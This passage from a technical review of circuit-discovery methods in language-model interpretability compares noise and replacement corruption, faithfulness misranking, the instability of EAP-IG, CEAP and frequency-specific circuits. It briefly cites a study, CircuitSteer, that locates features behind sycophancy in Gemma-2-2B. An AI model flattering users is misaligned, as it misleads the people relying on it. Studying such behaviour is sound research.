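Zhang and Nanda's main comparison is harder to explain as a choice between two good questions. One common way to corrupt a prompt is to add random noise, typically three times as large as the normal variation, to the numbers that represent the key words. The other is to replace those words with similar ones, as in the Eiffel Tower example.

An influential 2022 study by Meng and colleagues used noise to argue that language models retrieve facts in their early-to-middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated this kind of experiment on GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, with 145 pairs of factual prompts. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but with replacement the peak hardly stood out. The peak was two to five times higher under noise, depending on how many neighbouring layers they restored together. On addition and subtraction in another model,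 GPT-J, however, replacement gave the sharper peaks, by up to a factor of four, and on multiplication the two methods nearly agreed.

On Greater-Than, Zhang and Nanda describe the heads found by the two methods as "mostly disjoint", though their lists overlap a little more than that suggests. With logit difference as the metric, replacement picked out five helpful heads, three of which also appeared under noise. Noise added two more helpful heads and three harmful ones. One of those three, head 1 in layer 6, counted as helpful under either of their other two metrics, and noise is not much use for drawing a circuit if it can't establish whether a head helps or hurts.

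Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the mechanisms it is meant to test, because the model was never trained on such inputs. They checked this on the indirect-object task. On clean prompts, the name movers put an average of 58% of their attention on the right name. After replacement, they behaved normally, with the roles of the two names reversed. Under noise, they put 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' clean values recovered the whole logit difference after replacement, but only about half of it after noise.

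They recommend using replacement wherever suitable word pairs exist. This rests partly on agreement with earlier work, since they judge the replacement results on Greater-Than by whether other researchers had found the same heads, and consider them reasonable. This is a mild form of the same circularity as the human answer key. The attention measurements don't depend on that agreement and are good evidence for the recommendation on their own.

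The same worry applies to zeros and averages. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives the example of a component whose values lie on a circle. Their average is at the centre, where no real value falls.

How much these choices matter varies by task. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) describes a search for the circuits that the protein language model ESM-3 uses to recognise repeated stretches in a protein. The researchers corrupted the proteins in four ways, including masking and shuffling, and tested the circuits from each method on the others. The method changed the circuit's size more than its underlying mechanism. The choice mattered more in *CircuitSteer* (2026), which describes a search for features behind sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B, using multiple-choice questions.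 The search found nothing useful when the researchers took their comparison prompts from Wikipedia or general web text, because that text lacked the multiple-choice format. Randomly reshuffling the proper prompts made almost no difference. Corrupted inputs seem fairly safe when they differ from the clean ones only in the relevant information, but they can fail badly when they also differ in other ways.

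### Equal-sized circuits in the wrong order

The 20.6% of ACDC pairs that faithfulness ranked in the wrong order came from a larger experiment by Geng and colleagues. They compared only circuits with the same number of edges (or heads, on one task), because a larger circuit would naturally keep more of the behaviour.

Each circuit gets two measurements. Faithfulness, *F*, is the negative of the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's on 100 validation prompts, so higher is better. The researchers compute it under resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation. The yardstick, *Q*, comes from 100 separate test prompts and counts how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model. (On Greater-Than, it counts how often the circuit names a year that fits.) *Q* always uses resampling, with three different "donor" prompts supplying the replacement values for each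 test prompt. Call the circuit with the higher *Q* the better one, *B*, and the other the worse one, *W*. Faithfulness misranks the pair when

*Q*(*B*) > *Q*(*W*) and *F*(*W*) > *F*(*B*)

Geng and colleagues ran four discovery methods 30 times each on four language-model tasks: indirect object, Greater-Than, docstring, and completing an acronym. The fourth method, Edge-SP, trains a mask over the edges. They then compared the different circuits that each method had returned for the same task. The table gives the share of pairs that faithfulness misranked:

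| Method | Resampling | Mean | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Changing the metric didn't help. With all four methods pooled, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs under resampling, logit difference 16.4%, and the difference in probability 17.6%.

To rule out the discovery methods as the cause, Geng and colleagues also made circuits without them, by removing some components from the human-found circuit and adding the same number from elsewhere in the model. On Greater-Than, faithfulness misranked 4.4% of these pairs under resampling, 6.2% under mean ablation and 53.4% under zeros, which is slightly worse than chance. Only the replacement value changed between these tests, while the circuits and their *Q* values stayed the same. In the pairs misranked under zeros,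 the circuit ranked higher by faithfulness was on average 25.5 percentage points worse. Zeros weren't the worst choice on every task, since on the indirect-object task they misranked 19.5% of pairs and mean ablation misranked 24.7%.

Geng and colleagues propose "context distortion" as the explanation. The components inside a circuit still compute during the test, but some of their inputs have been removed or replaced with an average or with values from another prompt. A circuit can score well because it happens to tolerate those strange inputs, even if it does a worse job of reproducing the model.

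They tested this on 100 misranked pairs, which they chose so that the two circuits differed by at least 0.5 points and faithfulness got the order wrong on both the validation and the test prompts. The procedure went as follows:

1. Take the connections outside the circuits and group them by the component that reads them.
2. Pick some of the groups at random and give those connections the values they have when the full model runs normally on the same prompt. Leave all other replacement values alone.
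3. Check whether faithfulness now prefers the better circuit on the validation prompts.
4. If it does, make the same restoration on the test prompts and check again.

They tried ten random selections at each of five sizes, from 80% of the groups down to 5%. In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one selection corrected the order on both sets of prompts. Those 96 include 49 of the 50 cases that had gone wrong under resampling, which takes every replacement value from a real prompt, so a value that makes sense in one sentence can apparently still be disruptive in another.

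### A yardstick made with resampling

*Q* itself depends on an ablation, since Geng and colleagues have to overwrite everything outside a circuit to see its outputs. They used resampling throughout, so *Q* is a fixed standard, but it still reflects their choice of ablation.

On X-Proportion, for example, a circuit that uses some of its edges for constant information scores higher for them under zeros but not under resampling. A circuit of the same size that uses those edges for information that varies does the opposite. If *F* uses zeros and *Q* uses resampling, they may rank the two circuits differently without either being wrong. Some of the 53.4% could therefore arise because *F* and *Q* measure different things. If Geng and colleagues had measured *Q* with zeros, the results for zeros might have looked much better.

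They do have evidence against this reading. Ten of their tasks use small models that other researchers trained to contain a known circuit. On one of these, faithfulness under zeros ranked an edited circuit above the built-in one in 129 of 180 comparisons, although the built-in circuit matched the full model's answers 99.9% of the time. A score that so often ranks the built-in circuit lower is hard to defend. But a known circuit can be the right answer for one ablation and the wrong answer for another, as happened with the Tracr models, so this evidence weakens the objection without removing it.

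The objection doesn't apply to the resampling column, where *F* and *Q* use the same kind of ablation, but most of the misranked pairs there differ only slightly in *Q*. With 100 test prompts and three donors for each, *Q* is based on 300 answers for most of these tasks. Among the 959 pairs that faithfulness misranked, the median gap in *Q* was 0.67 points, or about two answers in 300, and only 36 gaps reached five points. Geng and colleagues set no minimum gap when they calculated these rates. If two circuits are equally good, chance determines which has the higher *Q*, and faithfulness will rank the other one higher about half the time. The range of 13.2% to 24.4% therefore probably overstates how often faithfulness ranks a meaningfully worse circuit higher.

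Some of the errors are real. In the experiment with edited circuits, 333 of the 2,879 pairs misranked under resampling differed by five points or more. Faithfulness seems to produce fairly rare large errors and many small ones that a new set of prompts might reverse.

The restoration experiment also needs careful interpretation. Each case had up to 50 attempts, and one success was enough. At the 80% level, both circuits ran with most of their surroundings back to normal, so the improved ranking is not very surprising. The smallest restorations are more impressive. At the 5% level, the ranking became correct in 60 cases, typically after about 17 connections were restored. But Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls, and they acknowledge that the restored values may give a circuit information it would not have computed itself. A useful control would make the same restorations for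 pairs that faithfulness had ranked correctly and count how many become wrongly ranked.

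## EAP-IG: rerunning one pipeline on new samples and settings

Geng and colleagues kept circuits fixed and changed how they scored them. Another way to test an automated method is to rerun the search on slightly different prompts or settings and count how many of the same edges it finds. Méloux and colleagues did this for EAP-IG, the gradient method that did best on average in the MIB benchmark.

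### From gradients to a circuit

ACDC measures an edge's importance with an experiment, while EAP estimates it. Write *a* for the value an edge carries on the clean prompt, *a*′ for its value on the corrupted prompt, and *M* for the metric, such as the logit difference. The edge's score is

EAP(*e*) = (*a*′ − *a*) · ∂*M*/∂*a*

The gradient ∂*M*/∂*a*, taken on the clean prompt, is the slope of the metric as the edge's value starts to move. EAP treats this slope as constant from *a* to *a*′, but it often changes. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues found that EAP overestimated the effect of patching by roughly a factor of two.

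The assumption can also make EAP miss an important edge. Suppose an edge's value falls from 1 on the clean prompt to 0 on the corrupted one. The metric stays at 4 until the value reaches 0.5, then falls steadily to 1. Patching the edge would lower the metric by 3 points, but EAP gives the edge a score of zero because the slope at the start is zero.

EAP-IG averages the slope over several points between the two prompts:

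EAP-IG(*e*) = (*a*′ − *a*) · (1/*m*) Σ ∂*M*/∂*a*, with the gradient taken at *x*′ + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *x*′) for *k* = 1, …, *m*

Here *x* and *x*′ are the lists of numbers that represent the clean and corrupted prompts, so the model runs on blends of the two. If the edge's value changes in proportion to the blend, five steps in the invented example give a slope of 6 at two points and 0 at the other three. EAP-IG then estimates a loss of 2.4, much closer to the true 3. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* recommends five steps because circuits were about equally faithful with any number of steps above two.

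The same paper gives a real example of the problem in subject–verb agreement, where a model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". EAP's circuits for this task in GPT-2 small were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored the edge from the input to the first MLP too low. EAP-IG scored that edge highly and avoided the failure.

The whole pipeline has four steps:

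1. Score every edge on every pair of clean and corrupted prompts.
2. Average each edge's scores over the pairs.
3. Start at the output and repeatedly add the edge with the largest score, positive or negative, that leads into a component already in the circuit.
4. Stop at a chosen number of edges and delete any that don't lie on a path from input to output.

The user has to choose the prompts, the metric, the replacement values and the number of edges. They also have to choose the number of steps, whether to blend the prompts or the internal values, and whether to combine scores with a sum or a median.

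### Edge scores as estimates

Step 2's result depends partly on which prompts happened to be in the sample, just as a poll's result depends partly on who was asked. Méloux and colleagues therefore treat the pipeline as a statistical estimator.

If an edge's score has mean μ and standard deviation σ across prompts, its average over *n* independent prompts has a standard error of σ/√*n*. The ratio σ/|μ| is the coefficient of variation, or CV. For an edge with a CV of 5, the standard error would be about 50% of the mean's magnitude with 100 prompts and about 16% with 1,000. An edge far above the cut-off would stay in the circuit despite that uncertainty, but one near it would be in some circuits and missing from others.

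Méloux and colleagues measured this variation in GPT-2 small, first by ablating edges one at a time and then with EAP. The exact effects from ablation varied considerably from prompt to prompt, so some of the instability would remain even with perfect measurements. EAP's scores were generally smaller and less spread out than the exact ones, but their CV was consistently higher, which means EAP adds some noise of its own.

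Running the search on more data should make its circuits agree more between runs, and *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports this effect in vision transformers, which process images.

### Three ways to change the prompts

Méloux and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a version of the second model tuned to follow instructions. The tasks were indirect object, Greater-Than and a simple form of subject–verb agreement. They changed the prompts in three ways:

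- Bootstrap: draw a new dataset of the same size from the original prompts, with replacement, so that some prompts appear twice and about a third not at all. They did this 100 times.
- New data: generate fresh prompts from the same source.
- Paraphrase: reword the prompts.

The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits:

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New data | Paraphrase |
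|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object, Llama-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement, Llama-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
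| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

A Jaccard index of 0.561 means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. If each circuit has 100 edges and they share 72, they contain 128 different edges between them, and 72/128 is about 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with Jaccard index *J* share a fraction 2*J*/(1 + *J*) of their edges, which gives 72% for the bootstrap, 88% for new data and 89% for paraphrases. At the lowest index in the table, 0.33, the circuits share about half their edges.

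For comparison, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* found that GPT-2 small's circuits for different tasks usually had a Jaccard index between 0.05 and 0.15, while its circuits for close variants of Greater-Than had an index of about 0.4. This is only a rough guide because those circuits were much larger. Still, two bootstrap runs on one task typically produce far more similar circuits than runs on two unrelated tasks.

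Most of the circuits behind the 1.00 for agreement in GPT-2 small had a single edge, which must run straight from the input to the output. Finding the same edge every time is a weak test. Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the agreement prompts, so the third average covers fewer cases than the other two. On the five cases that all three columns share, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

The gap between the first two columns is harder to explain. On the indirect-object task in Llama, the circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts under the bootstrap and only 15% with new data. Resampling alone is unlikely to cause this difference, because a bootstrap sample should vary about as much as a fresh sample of the same size. The bootstrap started from a fixed dataset that came with the EAP-IG paper, while the new prompts came from a generator, and the two sets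 of prompts may differ in ways that affect the search. The 0.561 is therefore weak evidence that drawing a new sample from the same source changes 28% of a circuit.

### Seven configurations of one method

Méloux and colleagues next kept the prompts fixed and varied the scoring formula, the way of combining scores, and the replacement value. For each task, they compared the circuits from seven configurations with the median circuit of the set. These are two of the three tasks for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, where "disagreement" is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers:

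| Configuration | Indirect object: edges | Jaccard | Disagreement | Greater-Than: edges | Jaccard | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3 | 0.286 | 69% | 23 | 0.417 | 20% |
| EAP-IG, blending internal values | 12 | 0.125 | 69% | 17 | 0.098 | 20% |
| EAP-IG, median of scores | 6 | 1.000 | 69% | 10 | 0.086 | 20% |
| EAP-IG, mean ablation | 7 | 0.182 | 72% | 28 | 1.000 | 19% |
| EAP-IG, mean ablation by word position | 6 | 1.000 | 82% | 33 | 0.298 | 41% |
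| EAP-IG, standard | 7 | 0.182 | 69% | 16 | 0.571 | 20% |
| Gradients at the two prompts only | 9 | 0.071 | 69% | 16 | 0.419 | 20% |

Some of these changes are tiny. The standard configuration sums each edge's scores, and using the median instead kept only two of the seven edges it had found on the indirect-object task. Few readers would think to ask whether a paper had used the sum or the median.

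But the Jaccard index is a harsh measure for circuits this small. The 0.071 comes from circuits of nine and six edges that share one edge, and one more shared edge would have raised it to 0.154. A difference in size also lowers the index, even when one circuit contains the other. On Greater-Than, the sizes and the overlap of 0.571 imply that all 16 edges of the standard circuit are among the 28 of the median one, so mean ablation added 12 edges and removed none.

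A more serious problem is that the indirect-object circuits disagree with the model on at least 69% of prompts, and the subject–verb agreement circuits disagree on 73% to 76%. These circuits don't explain the model's behaviour, so it matters less that they differ from each other.

The likely cause is the stopping rule. Méloux and colleagues started with 30 edges and added more only until some path connected the input to the output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* aimed for circuits that kept at least 85% of the model's performance with 1–2% of its edges, which would be 325 to 650 edges in GPT-2 small. Many of the circuits in the table are probably fragments of what a researcher would publish.

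Poor circuits don't account for all of the instability, though. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, every configuration that produced a circuit disagreed with the model on only 10% to 14% of prompts. Yet one of those circuits had five edges and shared only one with the 20-edge median circuit, so two nearly separate circuits matched the model's answers about equally well. Matching answers may be a lenient test, since *Have Faith in Faithfulness* found that EAP-IG circuits for this task recovered only about 60% of the logit difference even with hundreds of edges.

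EAP-IG's results also show signs of a stable core. Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once in GPT-2 small and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, whereas 330 random circuits of just 20 edges each would have included about 6,000. Seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, and 94 appeared in at least 30%. The circuits are drawn from the same small part of the network but often contain different edges within it.

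Mahale's grid, which mostly covers methods of the EAP family, helps to separate the effects of the settings. Across the grid, 73.2% of pairs gave different summaries of where the circuit lay and how large it was. Fixing the evaluation metric lowered this to 59.4%, and fixing the type of ablation lowered it to 70.1%. Fixing the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts, left it at 73.1%. In that experiment, the researcher's settings mattered far more than the sample of prompts. The metric's larger effect may be partly an artefact, because the rule for accepting a circuit rejected 63% to 78% of runs under three metrics and almost none under the fourth.

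### Noise, and what instability means

In another test, Méloux and colleagues corrupted GPT-2 small's prompts with noise at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. More noise generally made the circuits less faithful and less alike, but above 0.5 they became more alike again while performing badly. A search can therefore return nearly the same wrong circuit every time, so a high Jaccard index doesn't show that a circuit is correct. Méloux and colleagues suggest a strength of about 0.2 as a stress test, because the circuits varied most at that level while their average error was still fairly low.

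A low index also does not prove that a model has no single correct circuit, as Méloux and colleagues point out. A noisy method could miss the right circuit in a different way on each run. They recommend routinely reporting stability figures alongside any circuit.

How much the instability matters depends on what the circuit is for. *CircuitSteer* describes a method that uses circuits to adjust a model's behaviour. Circuits from two samples of examples had a Jaccard index of 0.58 for sycophancy and 0.77 for toxic text. But the adjustments built from them pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.97 and 0.90 respectively, where 1 means the same direction. Each adjustment averages over many features, so swapping a few edges changes it little, though it would still change an edge-by-edge description of the mechanism.

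Coarser descriptions also tend to vary less between seeds. *CircuitKIT* reports a Jaccard index between seeds of 0.80 to 0.92 for EAP-IG circuits made of whole components instead of edges, across all twelve combinations of model and task. A network has far fewer components than edges, which makes agreement easier.

### A steadier score

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, respond directly to Méloux and colleagues. They argue that some of the variation comes from a flaw in EAP-IG's formula, and propose a replacement called CEAP, for conductance-based EAP. Divide the route from the corrupted prompt to the clean one into *m* steps, and write *a*ₖ for the edge's value after step *k*. Then

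CEAP(*e*) = Σ (*a*ₖ₊₁ − *a*ₖ) · ∂*M*/∂*a*, with the gradient taken at step *k*, for *k* = 0, …, *m* − 1

EAP-IG gives every slope along the route the same weight. CEAP weights each slope by how far the edge's value moved during that step. The difference matters when the value moves unevenly, as in this example, simplified from Wu and colleagues' proof:

| | Movement in each step | Slope in each step | EAP-IG | CEAP | True effect |
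|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge A | 1, 3, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 5 × ⅔ = 3.3 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 2 |
| Edge B | 3, 3, 3 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 9 × ⅓ = 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 3 |

Most of A's movement happens while the metric is flat, so it has no effect. EAP-IG counts it anyway and ranks A above B.

Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a plain sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks edges correctly but EAP-IG may not. The proof doesn't cover a whole transformer, because later layers process the running sum in more complicated ways.

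To test stability, they took about 10,000 prompts per task and drew four subsamples of 1,000. They ran CEAP and EAP-IG on each subsample, which gave six pairs of circuits per method at every circuit size. The test covered indirect object identification, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement in four models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, with sentence templates kept separate. CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other as much as EAP-IG's did, or more. Both methods used 200 steps, so the gain didn't come from using more steps.

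However, CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful than EAP-IG's. Wu and colleagues checked faithfulness because a method could be perfectly stable by returning the same circuit for every task. CEAP doesn't do that, but although its circuits are more repeatable, there is little sign that they explain the model better.

Wu and colleagues also defend circuits against a complaint from Miller and colleagues, who had found that a circuit's score can swing wildly from one prompt to the next. They measure unfaithfulness as

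*U* = |1 − *Q*_circuit / *Q*_model|

where *Q* is the change in the metric between the corrupted and clean prompts. On one agreement prompt, *U* was 0.27 with 31 edges and rose to about 80 in a larger circuit. The worst scores came mostly from prompts where *Q*_model was close to zero, and the division inflated them. The plain difference between *Q*_circuit and *Q*_model tended to be smaller on those prompts. Wu and colleagues therefore call this variation "largely benign", and recommend averaging over prompts before dividing, as Wang and colleagues did for their 87%.

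This is convincing for the extreme scores but less so for the rest. In Wu and colleagues' own analysis, importance is spread over more edges on prompts where the behaviour is weak, so a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of the total. Even if there is less behaviour to explain on those prompts, the circuit explains less of it.

### Paraphrases and templates

Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic about whether a circuit stays the same when the wording changes. For each task, they used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts written in different templates. In GPT-2 small, the agreement prompts fell into two groups of templates. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Circuits also differed between templates in the other tasks and in a second small model.

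A circuit found on one prompt can reverse the model's preference on another. Two of the subject-verb agreement prompts were "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent". On the second prompt, the full model preferred the right verb form by 0.12 in probability. With only the circuit found on that prompt intact, the preference fell to 0.07. With only the circuit from the senators prompt intact, it was −0.22, meaning the model preferred the wrong form.

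Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase the task in endlessly many ways. They also tested models that other researchers had trained with most weights set to zero, hoping these would use one circuit for all templates. The sparse models still used different circuits for different templates.

This seems to contradict Méloux and colleagues, but the two studies tested different things. Méloux and colleagues' circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.799 under paraphrase, the highest of the three. Wu and colleagues cite them for the claim that paraphrasing can change circuits dramatically, but that average hardly supports it. The clearest split between templates was in subject–verb agreement, the one task that Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase. Wu and colleagues' templates for that task also vary the grammar, from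 just "The" and a noun to sentences with a second noun between the subject and its verb.

Averaging probably matters too. Méloux and colleagues found one circuit for each whole dataset, while Wu and colleagues found one for each prompt. Suppose, as an invented example, that edge A scores 10 on template 1 and 0 on template 2, that edge B scores 0 and 8, and that the cut-off is 3:

| Mix of prompts | Average for A | Average for B | Circuit |
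|---|---|---|---|
| Half template 1, half template 2 | 5 | 4 | A and B |
| Four-fifths template 1 | 8 | 1.6 | A |

Fresh prompts in the same proportions would return the same circuit every time, even though no single prompt uses both edges in the first row. A circuit can therefore be stable under resampling and still depend on a mixture of templates that somebody chose, often by inheriting another team's prompt generator. However, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that circuits with a Jaccard index as low as 0.37 can behave the same way, so different edges don't always mean a different computation.

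### Room for a preferred answer

Suppose an analyst hoped to see an edge that appears in 30% of Méloux and colleagues' 330 circuits. If they tried five of those runs at random, they would have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of finding it at least once. They could then publish that run and disclose all its settings, and anyone who repeated it would get the same circuit.

Nothing in these studies suggests that anyone has done this, and none of them varied what an analyst expected to find. CEAP may reduce the instability caused by sampling, but it can't reduce the instability caused by the choice of templates.

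## Choice of prompts: 75 circuits for one copying task

A new template changes a prompt's grammar as well as its words, so circuits from different templates may differ because the model is doing something different. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the template fixed and changed only how common the words were, to find out whether circuits that look different also work differently.

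### One task, five sources of words

The task is to copy a word from earlier in the prompt. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again, after which the model should predict the target. In a shortened, invented version, "river lamp stone chair cloud bread river lamp stone" should continue with "chair". The corrupted prompt has random words in place of the repeated ones, so it gives no clue about which word to copy.

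Bayat Makou and colleagues sorted lowercase words into four bands by how often they occur in the training text of the Pythia language models. The bands ran from low to very high frequency, and each had 703 words and the same mix of word lengths. A fifth condition, the control, drew from all four bands in proportion to frequency. The researchers found one circuit per condition in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and ran the whole process three times with fresh words, which produced 75 circuits.

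ACDC selected the edges, but researchers chose the task, the bands, the corruption and the threshold. They set one threshold per model using only the control prompts, so they couldn't tune it to a particular band. They also preferred ACDC to EAP-IG partly because EAP-IG's circuits, at the same size, kept only 2% to 15% of the accuracy of the four larger models.

The paper gives the version of ACDC's rule that limits total divergence, but the circuits' final divergences were more than a hundred times the threshold. The software presumably limited the increase from each removal separately.

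### The case for specialised circuits

Suppose a team had compared these circuits only by their edges:

| Model | Jaccard index, different bands | Jaccard index, same band, new draw | Share of a circuit's edges found in all five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.763 | 0.795 | 74% |
| 160M | 0.557 | 0.589 | 51% |
| 410M | 0.430 | 0.446 | 36% |
| 1B | 0.465 | 0.478 | 39% |
| 1.4B | 0.366 | 0.385 | 27% |

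In the largest model, circuits from different bands share only about half their edges. Circuits for low-frequency words are also larger, with 3.2% of the model's edges compared with 2.5% for very common words. Circuits from the two rarer bands get 92% of prompts right on the two more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands get only 72% right on the rarer ones. These measurements would all be correct, and the team could reasonably conclude from them that the model has extra machinery for rare words.

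The middle column of Jaccard indices shows that two runs on the same band differ almost as much as runs on different bands, so most of the difference is unrelated to word frequency. The remaining gap, between 0.013 and 0.032, is small but statistically reliable, so the choice of words does affect which edges ACDC selects.

### Testing each circuit on every band

The more important check is to test each circuit on words from the other bands. If a circuit contained machinery for rare words, it should help much more with rare words than with common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues started from the edges that all five conditions shared and measured how much accuracy the rest of each circuit added:

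| Model | Shared edges alone | Whole circuit, own band | Whole circuit, other bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 30% | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 62% | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 51% | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 42% | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 12% | 88% | 86% |

They summarise the comparison as transfer efficiency:

transfer efficiency = average gain on other bands / gain on own band

In the 1.4B model, the extra edges add 75.6 percentage points on their own band and 73.3 on the others, an efficiency of 97%. The smallest model has the lowest efficiency, 81%, but it is a poor test because the full model gets only 30% to 67% of prompts right. The same number of random edges adds only 1 to 3 points.

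The paper describes the added edges as band-specific, meaning that only one condition selected them. But the reported gains equal the entire difference between the shared edges and the whole circuit, while the paper also finds that edges from a single condition contribute almost nothing. The test therefore seems to have included edges that two, three or four conditions shared, which makes good transfer less surprising. Still, if the truly band-specific edges add almost nothing on any band, they aren't specialised machinery.

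A looser core, made up of the edges that at least three of the five conditions selected, supports the same conclusion. In the four larger models, it closed at least 99% of the gap in accuracy between the strict core and the whole circuit. In the 1.4B model, accuracy rose from 12% to roughly 88%.

However, the averages hide the 72% result. In the largest model, circuits from common words perform noticeably worse on rare words, so the circuits are not fully interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the circuits from rare words are larger and contain most of the edges in the common-word circuits, plus others.

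A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points in accuracy also remains for a circuit's own band. Depending on the model, the test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, so it could easily miss a smaller one. Bayat Makou and colleagues suspect that resampling caused the advantage, since it vanished when they used zeros as the replacement values. That argument is weak for the three largest models, where zeros left almost no accuracy to compare. When they used averages instead, the gap in those models grew to 5 to 7 percentage points, although it was not statistically significant.

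### Whether the same prompts go wrong

Two circuits can have the same accuracy and still fail on different prompts. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong in 78% to 93% of cases. This is about what chance would give at the circuits' accuracies. For example, two circuits that are each right 90% of the time would match on 82% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated (0.9² + 0.1²).

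Mahale makes this correction with Cohen's kappa, defined as

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Across the indirect-object circuits in the grid, it was 0.015. Mahale presents this as evidence against the idea that discovery simply samples from a set of interchangeable circuits.

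The two studies conflict less than this suggests. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words but kept one pipeline, while Mahale also changed the pipeline. A third of Mahale's circuits have only ten edges, and the smallest circuits were right only about half the time, which is too inaccurate to call them interchangeable explanations. But kappa stayed below 0.05 even for circuits that were right about 95% of the time, so their few errors mostly fell on different prompts. Similar average accuracy is good evidence that two circuits can both do a task, but much weaker evidence that they do it in the same way.

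### Swapped states and a task with two rules

Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't use the circuits. In these interchange interventions, a form of activation patching, they copied the full model's internal state at the last word, in a chosen layer, from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another, and checked whether the model then gave the first prompt's target. At the best layer, it did so at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. The success rates for swaps between bands and within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. However, the best layer was always at or near the end of the network, where the state may already contain the answer. The result shows that the model represents the answer in the same form across bands, but it could still have computed the answer differently in each.

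A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have detected one. To check this, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt determines whether the model should copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the query, or ignore the rest of the context and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling attention heads damaged only the copying and disabling MLPs damaged only the memorised answers, so the researchers knew before searching for circuits that the two rules used different parts of the model.

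The pipeline detected the difference in all six models. Circuits for different rules had a Jaccard index of 0.211, against 0.789 for repeated runs on one rule. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −6%, so the extra edges for one rule did not help with the other. This is a convincing check for mechanisms that use separate types of component, but weaker evidence about whether the pipeline would detect a subtle difference between two mechanisms that share most of their parts.

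They then repeated the main comparison on subject–verb agreement, with another 75 circuits. The model had to choose between "is" and "are" when a noun of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb. Transfer efficiency was 94% to 99% across the three frequency bands they could match for word length. The 410M model was the only one whose circuits did significantly better on their own band, by 1.9 percentage points. Low-frequency circuits were no longer consistently larger, and in four of the five models the direction of better transfer between rare and common words reversed. The explanation that models use extra machinery for rare words, if based on the copying task alone, would therefore have failed on this one.

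This replication changed only the words within one sentence pattern, so it doesn't show what happens when the pattern itself changes. Wu and colleagues found that agreement circuits for different patterns shared almost no edges.

### Whole components or single connections

The transfer results also depend on how strictly the test treats a circuit's edges. If a head's output feeds into 100 later components and the circuit includes two of those connections, edge-level scoring keeps the two and overwrites the other 98. Source-level scoring keeps all 100 because the head is the source of at least one selected edge.

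Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the edges shared by all five conditions both ways. In the 1.4B model, this core got 12% of prompts right at edge level and about 97% at source level. In the smallest model, the gap was 22 percentage points. A researcher who used source-level scoring could present the core as a nearly complete explanation of copying, even though most of its success under that scoring comes from connections outside it.

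The 85 points are an extreme case, because the strict core is incomplete by construction. A whole circuit that scores 88% could gain at most 12 points. Still, the scoring level is easy to overlook in a software setting or an appendix. Source-level scoring can also make two different lists of edges look equally good, because it restores the connections that each one leaves out.

Researchers face a related trade-off when they choose the units of the circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that circuits made of whole components are consistent across inputs but overlap heavily between unrelated tasks, largely because they contain the same MLPs. Circuits made of individual neurons are specific to a task but inconsistent across inputs. Circuits made of whole components are therefore not a better account of the task just because they are more consistent.

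### Several correct circuits, one published circuit

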